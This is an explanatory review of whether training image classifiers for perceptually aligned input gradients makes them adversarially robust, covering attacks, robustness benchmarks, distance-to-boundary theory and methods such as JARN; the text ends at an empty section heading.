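# Does training a classifier for perceptually aligned gradients make it adversarially robust?

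## Input gradients, adversarial robustness and the question of which causes which

Some image classifiers have perceptually aligned gradients (PAG). The derivative of such a classifier's output with respect to the input pixels, drawn as a picture, has structure that people recognise, and changing the image along that derivative adds visible features of the class in question. Most classifiers' derivatives look like static. Researchers first reported PAG in 2018 in classifiers trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier give the wrong label. They have since found PAG in other kinds of robust classifiers, and some have asked whether, conversely, training a classifier to have aligned gradients would make it robust.

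### Classifiers, gradients and attacks

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the prediction is the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Standard training uses only this loss, on unmodified images.

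Backpropagation, which computes how the loss depends on the weights, can also compute how a classifier's output or loss depends on the pixels. The result is an input gradient, an array with the shape of the image in which each entry gives how fast the output or loss changes as that pixel value increases. The class gradient is the input gradient of a single class's logit, so a small step along the class gradient for "dog" raises the dog score. The loss gradient is the input gradient of the classification loss for the correct label, so a small step along it raises that loss without targeting a particular wrong class.

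*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2023) defines an adversarial example as an image $x + \delta$ that the classifier gets wrong, where the perturbation $\delta$ comes from a permitted set $\Delta$, called the threat model. Ideally $\Delta$ would contain every change that leaves a human observer's answer the same, but nobody can write that set down, so researchers instead allow all perturbations up to some size $\epsilon$. Under the L-infinity norm, size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Under the L2 norm, it is the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot. A robustness figure holds for one norm and one $\epsilon$. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation of L2 length 1.74,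 well outside the L2 radius of 0.5 that is common for the same dataset.

The usual way to look for adversarial examples is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the loss gradient at the current image, takes a step of size $\alpha$ along it, moves the result back inside the permitted set if it has left, and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_\epsilon\big(\delta + \alpha \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y)\big)$$

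A targeted version moves towards a chosen wrong class.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. At each step the trainer searches for the perturbation that hurts the current network most, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big]$$

The search makes training slower, and the resulting classifiers usually have lower accuracy on clean images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) illustrated the loss of accuracy with a simple model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In the model, one feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many others each correlate with the label very weakly. A classifier that averages the weak features can exceed 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each of them by a tiny amount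 reverses the average, and accuracy falls below 1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays at 95% with or without the attack. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its vector of weights, so the standard classifier's gradient is spread over thousands of weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on the strong one. Real networks are not linear, but the model is still useful for thinking about their gradients.

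### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. This matters most when the defence interferes with the attack. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are zero or misleading, so PGD fails and measured robust accuracy is high, even though other search methods can still find adversarial examples. For this reason, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, exclude classifiers that have zero input gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop at prediction time. Such defences, they write, often make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much.

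AutoAttack is the standard answer to the problem. It runs four attacks, APGD-CE, APGD-DLR, FAB and Square Attack (*Auto-ART*, 2026), with no settings for the evaluator to tune. The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses, so a defence that flattens only the cross-entropy will not stop both. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into another class. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein, who built AutoAttack, applied it to more than 50 published defences and found lower robustness than the original papers had claimed for almost all of them.

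AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that grew out of the benchmark, therefore also records the best attack known for each model, including attacks researchers designed for that model. One defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, scores 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% when two of AutoAttack's component attacks are run with more restarts. MeanSparse, an operator added to an already robust network, has the highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 table, 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operator reduced this to 73.10%.

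The table below shows that leaderboard in April 2026 for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity perturbations of 8/255. Many experiments on gradient alignment use ResNet-18, a relatively small network, so its rows are a fairer comparison for those experiments than the top row.

| Entry on RobustBench | Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest entry, with 300 million synthetic training images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
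| Best of ResNet-18 size, with 100 million synthetic images | PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| Best ResNet-18 with no synthetic images noted | ResNet-18 | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| Original PGD adversarial training (2018) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Standard training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best entry in April 2026 reached 42.66%. For L2 perturbations of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the top RobustBench entry in late 2020 reached 80.53% and the best ResNet-18 reached 67.68%, so these figures are only a rough floor for what is possible now. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger photographs, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations, a record at the time. This self-reported result used a one-billion-parameter model and a billion training images.

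### How researchers found alignment in robust classifiers

In the same 2018 paper, Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks as images, for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. They only scaled the gradients and clipped extreme values. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

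Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a much larger $\epsilon$ than the one used in training, to make the changes easy to see. The result was a noisy copy of the original image for a standard network, but often looked like a member of another class for a robust one. Because following a robust network's gradient produces meaningful changes, they also inferred that its robustness is less likely to come from gradients that are useless to an attacker. The evidence was a set of pictures, and they called the experiments "only exploratory".

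In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the gradients of a robust classifier to generate images. They started from a blurry random image, drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the target class, and used PGD to raise that class's score. With small changes, the same procedure filled in missing regions of photographs and turned horses into zebras. On ImageNet, the generated images had an Inception Score of 259.0, against 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. (The Inception Score is high when another classifier labels the images confidently and the labels vary.) The robust classifier did far worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers explain that their samples are essentially adversarial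 examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one that computes the Inception Score. The Inception Score therefore overstates how realistic the images are.

The ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used for these images was only 45% accurate, so a network can have useful gradients and still be a mediocre classifier. Their procedure also had problems with a horse-and-zebra classifier trained for L-infinity robustness, because the network had relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. A robust classifier's gradient shows whatever the classifier has learned to use, which may not be the object a person would look at.

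Both papers used adversarial training, which left open whether alignment came from robustness or from some peculiarity of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, a different route to robustness. A smoothed classifier returns the average output of a base network over many noisy copies of the image:

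$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x + \varepsilon)\big]$$

The averaging guarantees that the prediction stays constant within an L2 ball around $x$, with a radius that can be calculated from the scores. Adversarial training gives no such guarantee for large networks. Kaur and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained on images with Gaussian noise, smoothed it with $\sigma = 0.5$, and repeated the synthesis experiments, estimating each gradient as the mean over 20 noisy copies. With perturbations of L2 length 40, the images took on coherent features of the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network but not for a standard one. Some images lacked overall coherence, such as a "solar dish" made of several overlapping dishes. More noise makes a smoothed classifier more robust but less accurate. It also tended to produce a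 single instance of the target class, whereas less noise scattered the features around the image.

So alignment does not depend on adversarial training. The result is limited, though, because the base network still trained on randomly perturbed images, and averaging gradients over noisy copies is itself known to produce cleaner gradient images. Kaur and colleagues concluded that alignment may be a general property of robust classifiers, but said that the root cause remained unclear.

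### What the word "aligned" covers

By 2023 the term PAG covered several observations. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, list three: a robust model's gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, following the gradient step by step produces an image of the chosen class, and gradients averaged over noisy copies look sharper than the raw gradients of standard models. They read Kaur and colleagues as using PAG for the second observation, and Ganz and colleagues as using it for the first.

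The two claims call for different evidence. Highlighting concerns one gradient at one natural image. Generation depends on hundreds of gradients along a path that ends far from the starting image. Kaur and colleagues moved images by an L2 distance of 40, while Tsipras and colleagues trained their L2-robust ImageNet classifiers against perturbations of length 1. A classifier could in principle have sensible gradients at photographs and poor ones further out. Researchers nevertheless move between the two claims. Ganz and colleagues describe PAG as gradients that agree with human perception, but they test for it by running a large targeted attack and looking at the resulting image, which tests generation.

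Researchers in this literature mostly judge alignment by looking at images. Ganz and colleagues call PAG "a qualitative trait" with no established metric, and say one is hard to define because there are countless ways to alter an image so that it looks more like a dog, and none of them is the correct gradient. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) had already noted that claims about robust models and human perception rested mostly on visualisations, and that an in-depth study involving human perception was missing. Srinivas and colleagues are an exception, as they score a gradient by its similarity to the output of a generative model. Elsewhere, "more aligned" often means that the researchers thought the images looked better. That judgment is adequate for telling a robust network from a standard one, but much weaker for ranking two networks whose images both look reasonable.

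### Three ways to explain the link

Robust classifiers have aligned gradients and standard ones do not. At least three accounts fit that pattern.

Alignment might cause robustness. Ganz and colleagues motivate this idea by comparison with people, who can say what would have to change for a frog to become a dog, and whose judgement does not shift when other things change. If a classifier's output responds only to such visible changes, an invisible perturbation should have little effect on it.

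Alignment might instead follow from robustness. Tsipras and colleagues argued along these lines that adversarial training forces a network to ignore small pixel changes, which people also ignore, so the network ends up responding to features closer to those people respond to. This argument doesn't imply that a network with perceptually aligned gradients must ignore small changes.

A third property might instead cause both perceptually aligned gradients and robustness. Srinivas and colleagues propose one candidate, off-manifold robustness, meaning that a classifier is less sensitive to changes that move an image off the surface where natural images lie than to changes along it. If the two share a cause, a training method could improve the gradients without changing that cause, and so without making the classifier robust.

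More pictures of robust networks cannot distinguish between these three explanations, because all three predict the same pictures. Testing them requires changing the gradients and seeing whether robustness changes too. But the same weights determine both the gradients and the predictions, so every intervention on the gradients alters the whole function. The workable version of the causal claim is that a training term that rewards alignment, and does not increase robustness in any other way, produces classifiers that withstand attack. Ruling out other ways the term could increase robustness is difficult.

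Perturbed training images are the most obvious confound in testing whether aligned gradients make a network robust. Tsipras, Kaur and their colleagues had already found that networks trained on adversarial or noisy images come out both robust and aligned, and Ganz and colleagues point out that using such training to test the reverse would be circular. In their conference slides they also rule out penalties on the length of the input gradient, because these are known to make networks more robust whatever direction the gradient takes. Their own alignment loss depends only on the angle between the gradient and a target, but it can still change the gradient's length as a side effect.

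The choice of target gradients can also confound the experiment. The easiest source of well-aligned gradients is an adversarially trained classifier, but its gradients carry information about which features survive an attack. A student network trained to match them may inherit the classifier's robustness. The experiment would then show that robustness can transfer between networks, and alignment would perhaps be incidental. Targets made from ordinary class images or from a generative model avoid this problem.

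Even when the intervention is clean, high accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness for these methods in particular, because their training term changes the input gradients that PGD relies on. Square Attack, which never computes a gradient, is a useful check, as is any attack that uses perturbations computed on a different network.

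## What a gradient's direction and length say about robustness

An attack succeeds when it moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary, where another class's logit overtakes the predicted class's. In a robust classifier, that boundary is far from natural images. The input gradient gives an estimate of the distance, and the formula for the estimate shows which properties of a gradient matter for robustness.

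### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Let $c$ be the predicted class for an image $x$ and $j$ any other class. The logit gap $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ is positive, and the label changes once a perturbation $\delta$ brings the gap down to zero. Close to $x$ the classifier is approximately linear, so $\delta$ changes the gap by about $(\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x)) \cdot \delta$. The effect of a small perturbation on the label therefore depends on the difference between the two class gradients.

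Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of a given size can do. The inner product of two vectors is at most the $L_p$ norm of one times the $L_q$ norm of the other, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and a well-chosen perturbation reaches this maximum. The $L_q$ norm is the dual of the $L_p$ norm. Setting the maximum change equal to the gap, and taking the class that is easiest to reach, gives the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary:

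$$d_p(x) = \min_{j \neq c} \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|_q}$$

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack. The attack steps to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the perturbations it found averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 length. The procedure is greedy, so smaller perturbations may exist.

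The L2 norm is its own dual. For L-infinity attacks, the dual is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The best L-infinity attack moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that reduces the gap. Each pixel value then reduces the gap by $\epsilon$ times the absolute value of its gradient entry, so the total reduction is $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient.

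Robustness to L-infinity attacks therefore depends on how the gradient is spread across its entries. Suppose two classifiers each have a logit gap of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image and a gradient difference of L2 length 1, so both have an estimated L2 distance of 1. If all 3,072 entries of the gradient difference have the same magnitude, its L1 norm is 55.4 and the estimated L-infinity distance is 4.6/255. If only 30 entries are non-zero, with equal magnitudes, the L1 norm is 5.5 and the estimated distance is 46.6/255. Concentrated gradients help against L-infinity attacks, whether or not a person would recognise anything in them.

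The length of the gradient matters only in relation to the gap. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both the gradients and the gap ten times larger without moving the boundary. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, use this to explain why one early defence failed. The defence raised the softmax temperature, which divides the logits. This shortened the gradients but also pushed all class probabilities towards the same value.

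### Linear classifiers and data on a subspace

The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. With two classes, the sign of the score $w \cdot x + b$ decides the label, the gradient of the score is the weight vector $w$ at every image, and the L2 distance to the boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$.

Now suppose that all natural images lie on a subspace $P$, a flat surface with fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Split the weight vector into a part $w_P$ along the subspace and a part $w_\perp$ at right angles to it. The inner product of $w_\perp$ with every natural image is zero, so it affects no prediction on natural images. An attacker who has to stay on the subspace finds the boundary at a distance $m = |w \cdot x + b| / \|w_P\|$. An attacker who may leave it can exploit $w_\perp$ as well, and finds the boundary at

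$$d = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|} = m \, \frac{\|w_P\|}{\|w\|} = m \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and the subspace. With $m = 2$, the distance is 2 at an angle of 0°, 1 at 60°, 0.35 at 80° and 0.03 at 89°. For an L2 threat model with $\epsilon = 0.5$, the image is safe as long as the angle stays below 75.5°. All these classifiers give identical answers on natural images. The length of the weight vector drops out, because doubling $w$ and $b$ doubles both the score and $\|w\|$.

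This is the clearest case in which aligning a gradient makes a classifier more robust. Rotating $w$ into the subspace while holding the predictions fixed moves the boundary from a distance of $m \cos\theta$ to $m$, but no further. The value of $m$ depends on the direction of $w_P$ within the subspace, so a classifier whose gradient lies entirely along the subspace may still have a boundary close to the images.

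Tanay and Griffin (2016) show in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that such a tilt can have almost no effect on clean accuracy. If the images don't vary at all along some direction, tilting the boundary towards that direction changes no labels, and if they vary only a little, it changes very few. In their example, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the other relevant direction, and a tilt from 9° to 81° changes 0.2% of the labels. By the cosine formula, that tilt shrinks distances to the boundary to about a sixth of what they were.

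Training could remove the tilt, but standard training has little reason to. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. When the data lie on a linear subspace, gradient descent only ever adds multiples of training images to the first-layer weights, so the component of the weights outside the subspace keeps its random starting value. Melamed and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the part of the input gradient at right angles to the subspace has a length of at least

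$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m'} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}},$$

where $k/m'$ is the share of hidden units that are active for the image and $\ell/d$ is the share of the $d$ input dimensions that lie outside the subspace. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions out of 3,072 account for 90% of the variance. If the data lay exactly on those 98 and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.49, however long the training went on.

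When the dimensions outside the subspace greatly outnumber the hidden units, the same weights also produce a single small perturbation that fools the network on many inputs. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing large ones reduces the problem. In this setting, the unwanted part of the gradient is what makes the network vulnerable, so removing it improves both alignment and robustness. The proof assumes one hidden layer and a flat data surface, and real image classifiers meet neither condition exactly.

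In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjecture that adversarial training may remove the tilt too. They point out that loss gradients are generally perpendicular to the decision boundary, so a boundary without tilt has gradients along the image manifold. In a two-dimensional toy problem, adversarial training straightened the boundary, and stronger attacks during training straightened it more. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, they measured how far adversarial examples lay from the nearest image that a generative model could reconstruct, and found that the distance was smaller for adversarially trained networks. This supports the claim that robustness leads to alignment, though the generative model only approximates the manifold.

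Srinivas and colleagues later proved that, in the limit of very small noise, a non-linear classifier's gradients lie along the manifold if and only if the classifier is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise.

### Alignment with the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, used the image itself as the yardstick. They define the alignment of a classifier at $x$ as

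$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla f_c(x)|}{\|\nabla f_c(x)\|},$$

which is the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the class gradient of the predicted class. For a linear two-class classifier with no bias term ($b = 0$), this is exactly the distance to the boundary.

Most image classifiers are piecewise linear, and Etmann and colleagues showed that each logit of such a network splits into $f_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla f_i(x) + \beta_i(x)$. The term $\beta_i$ collects the contribution of the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. Let $j$ be the class with the nearest linearised boundary, $g = \nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_j(x)$ and $\beta = \beta_c(x) - \beta_j(x)$. Then the first-order distance in the L2 norm satisfies

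$$d_2(x) = \left| \frac{x \cdot g}{\|g\|} + \frac{\beta}{\|g\|} \right| \le \frac{|x \cdot g|}{\|g\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|}.$$

The first term of the equality depends only on the angle between $g$ and the image, and the length of $g$ enters only through the bias term. If $\beta$ is zero, the length has no effect, as in the linear case. When $\beta$ is substantial, two classifiers can have the same gradient direction at $x$ but quite different distances to the boundary.

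The theorem gives an upper bound, so if the classifier is robust at $x$ and the bias term is small, the gradient difference must be aligned with the image, but an aligned gradient doesn't guarantee a large distance. The same equality also gives a lower bound, $|x \cdot g|/\|g\| - |\beta|/\|g\|$. This bound is useful only when the bias term is small, and it concerns the gradient difference, not the class gradient that $\alpha$ uses. Etmann and colleagues relate the two gradients by adding an error term that grows with the angle between them. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021), a later defence that trains for alignment, cites the upper bound as the link to robustness, but that bound alone doesn't show that alignment makes a classifier robust.

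To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They varied the strength of a gradient-norm penalty to produce different levels of robustness, then attacked 1,000 images per network with three L2 attacks. On ImageNet, median alignment rose steadily with median robustness. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off around the point where the bias terms began to dominate the logit gap.

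Within a single network, alignment and robustness were well correlated across individual MNIST images, but there was no visible correlation on ImageNet. The first-order distance closely tracked the distance found by the strong Carlini-Wagner attack on both datasets, so the correlation is missing on ImageNet mainly because alignment doesn't track the first-order distance there. Etmann and colleagues suggest that the penalty on gradient length makes ImageNet networks more linear, which strengthens the connection between alignment and robustness on average. In all their networks, alignment followed from that penalty, so the experiment can't show that alignment produces robustness.

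Etmann and colleagues' alignment measure is also only loosely related to what people see. A CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.45 has an L2 length of about 25, so in a network without bias terms, a distance of 1 requires a cosine of only 0.04 between the image and the gradient, an angle of 87.7°. Black pixels have the value zero, so they contribute nothing to the inner product, even if the classifier relies on a region being empty. Shifting or rescaling the pixel values also changes the score. Etmann and colleagues proposed a penalty that would increase alignment directly, but warned that part of it also shortens the gradient, which would make it hard to tell whether alignment caused any gain in robustness.

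### Gradients at one point and in the ball around it

The first-order estimate uses the gradient at $x$, while an attacker can search the entire ball of radius $\epsilon$. Finlay and Oberman give a condition that takes this into account. Let $\ell$ be a loss that is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong, namely the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. Let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the largest amount by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear approximation within the ball, over all images. No perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$ can change the label if

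$$\frac{-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_q} \ge \epsilon.$$

Training the gradients at data points controls only $\nabla \ell(x)$. If the classifier bends sharply near $x$, $\omega(\epsilon)$ is large and the condition fails, even if the gradient at $x$ looks good. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate $\omega(\epsilon)$ by sampling, so for real networks the condition is a heuristic and does not certify robustness.

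Changing a function's values very slightly can give it almost any gradient at a point. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, illustrate this by adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the loss. With an amplitude of 0.01 and a frequency of 1,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.01 but can change its slope with respect to each pixel value by as much as 10.

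A similar trick can satisfy an alignment loss. For a standard classifier and a training image $x_0$, let $u_i$ be the target gradient for class $i$ minus the classifier's gradient for that class at $x_0$. Adding $a \sin(u_i \cdot (x - x_0)/a)$ to each logit $f_i$ makes every class gradient at $x_0$ equal its target, but changes no logit by more than $a$ at any input. With $a = 0.001$, the classifier is practically as vulnerable as before. It may even look more robust, because PGD starting at $x_0$ would follow the sine terms instead of the slope of the original logits, which is a form of gradient masking.

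Trained networks are unlikely to learn anything so contrived, but the construction shows that an alignment loss at the training images can constrain the classifier across the ball only if something else contributes, such as a network's tendency to vary smoothly. Ganz and colleagues apply their alignment loss only at training images. They check the result with a long targeted attack on test images, which is more informative than a picture of the gradient at $x_0$ would be, since a ripple around the starting point would not lead to a recognisable object far away.

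### Aligned class gradients with a noisy difference

Alignment losses usually compare each class gradient with its own target, but the distance formula contains only differences between class gradients. Two gradients can each be very close to a meaningful direction while their difference is noise. Let $s$ be a meaningful unit vector and $n$ a noise unit vector perpendicular to it. The gradients $10s + n$ and $10s - n$ both have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with $s$, but their difference is $2n$, so the direction that moves an image from one class to the other is only noise.

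If both gradients lay exactly on the image manifold's tangent plane, their difference would too. Small errors in the gradients can move the difference off the plane, and this problem is worst when the targets for different classes are similar. Some of the targets that Ganz and colleagues use are similar because they point from the current image $x$ towards a representative image $r_i$ of each class. Each of these targets is $r_i - x$, so they all contain $-x$. A network can score well by learning $-x$ and still get the differences $r_i - r_j$ wrong.

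In Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the share of their upper bound that came from alignment of the class gradient was about seven times as large for the most robust network as for the least robust. In the least robust networks, most of the bound came from error terms, including the mismatch between the class gradient and the gradient difference.

### Adding a function to every logit

An exact version of this problem comes from the softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret add the same function $h(x)$ to every logit, so that $\tilde f_i(x) = f_i(x) + h(x)$. The probabilities become

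$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{h(x)} e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{h(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}},$$

which are the same as before. The loss and its gradient are therefore unchanged, and so is every difference between two logits. Each class gradient, however, has changed by $\nabla h(x)$, and $h$ can be any differentiable function. Someone who wants the class gradient for "dog" to look like a bicycle can choose $h$ accordingly. The new classifier makes the same predictions on every image, natural or adversarial, so its robust accuracy is exactly the same.

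*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an ImageNet network. The paper tests Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to make heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction. Altering the network in this way strongly distorted the heatmaps computed from logits but left those computed from softmax probabilities unchanged.

The shift adds the same vector to every class gradient, so it cannot set each one separately, but it can still make an alignment loss small when the targets are similar to one another. For example, adding $-\tfrac{k}{2}\|x\|^2$ to every logit adds $-kx$ to every class gradient. Suppose the targets are $r_i - x$, and each representative image $r_i$ is orthogonal to $x$ and 0.3 times as long. For large $k$, every class gradient then has a cosine similarity of about 0.96 with its target, but the classifier is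 no more robust than before. Aligning differences between class gradients, or the gradients of log-probabilities, avoids this problem because the shift affects neither.

Standard networks can therefore have arbitrary class gradients, yet their gradients usually show some structure. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised density, so that $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to the probability of seeing image $x$ together with label $i$. Under this reading,

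$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(y = i \mid x) + \nabla \log p(x).$$

The first term concerns the classification. The second is the score of the network's implicit model of images. It is the same for every class, so it has no effect on which label the network predicts, and it is the part that the shift $h$ changes. A class gradient can look like a natural image because this second term resembles the score of real images.

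Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesised that a classifier's gradients look better when its implicit density is closer to that of the data. To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with either a score-matching term, which brings the class gradients closer to the score of the data, an "anti-score-matching" term, which does the opposite, or a gradient-norm penalty. They then generated images by following each network's class gradients from random inputs, and had an independently trained classifier judge whether the images belonged to the intended class.

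| Network | Clean accuracy | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| With anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| With gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| With score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

The gradient maps followed the same order. Those of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks looked more aligned, and those of the anti-score-matched network were the noisiest. Gradients from the first two networks even identified the pixels that were unimportant to the standard network more accurately than the standard network's own gradients did. It is unclear which of the two methods is better, because another setting of the score-matching term reached 85.64% on the image test at 75.37% accuracy.

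Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching might have effects similar to those of adversarial training, but they did not attack any of the networks. A gain in robustness would also have been hard to attribute to the class gradient's direction, because the score-matching objective includes the gradient's squared length.

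## Training gradients to look like images or to match a robust model's

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained classifiers to have image-like input gradients and reported that this made them more robust. An independent test later found almost no robustness in a network trained the same way. Other experiments from before 2022 trained networks to match the gradients of an already robust network. These networks did better, but it is harder to say whether alignment was the reason.

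### JARN: gradients that pass for images

Chan and colleagues' method, JARN, borrows from generative adversarial networks. In those, one network generates images while another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. JARN puts the classifier in the generator's place. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, it computes the loss gradient $J(x)$, passes it through a small adaptor network $A$, and gives the result to a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that its input is a real training image. The adversarial term is

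$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(A(J(x)))\big)\big].$$

The discriminator maximises this term. The classifier minimises its usual cross-entropy loss plus $\lambda_{adv} \mathcal{L}_{adv}$, so it is trained to label images correctly while producing gradients that the discriminator classifies as images.

JARN uses the adaptor because even a robust network's gradients have a different distribution of pixel values from photographs, so the discriminator could too easily tell them apart. The adaptor is a single layer that treats each pixel location separately, so it can change colours and contrast, but edges and shapes have to come from the gradient. It can also rescale its input, so JARN does little to constrain the gradient's length directly.

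Chan and colleagues proved that the adversarial term is at its minimum when the adapted gradient reproduces the input image. They linked this to Etmann and colleagues' theorem, but that theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The adversarial term is also at its minimum whenever the adapted gradients, taken together, have the same distribution as the training images. The term could therefore be at its minimum even if each gradient resembled some other image and showed no features of the relevant class.

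JARN also adds uniform random noise of up to $\epsilon$ to each training image. Chan and colleagues included a network trained with the noise alone, which shows how much the noise contributes. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results against PGD with 5, 10 and 20 steps, for L-infinity perturbations of 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
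| Standard | 95.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform noise only | 94.0% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 95.7% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| One-step adversarial training | 91.7% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| JARN plus one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, JARN reached 26.79% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 9.21% for training with noise alone and 1.96% for standard training. On MNIST, with a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.3, it reached 98.1%, while the standard network scored 0%. Chan and colleagues concluded that making gradients more image-like improves robustness and takes less than a third of the training time of seven-step adversarial training.

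Some of these figures already looked doubtful. JARN's accuracy on CIFAR-10 nearly halved each time the number of attack steps doubled, so PGD was still finding new adversarial examples when it stopped. Seven-step adversarial training lost only 1.4 points between 10 and 20 steps. On MNIST, JARN's accuracy was 98.1% after both 5 and 40 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) published a large comparison the following year, in which the best MNIST network kept only 93.96% under AutoAttack. That comparison didn't include JARN on MNIST, so it doesn't provide an independent check of the 98.1%.

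### The independent test

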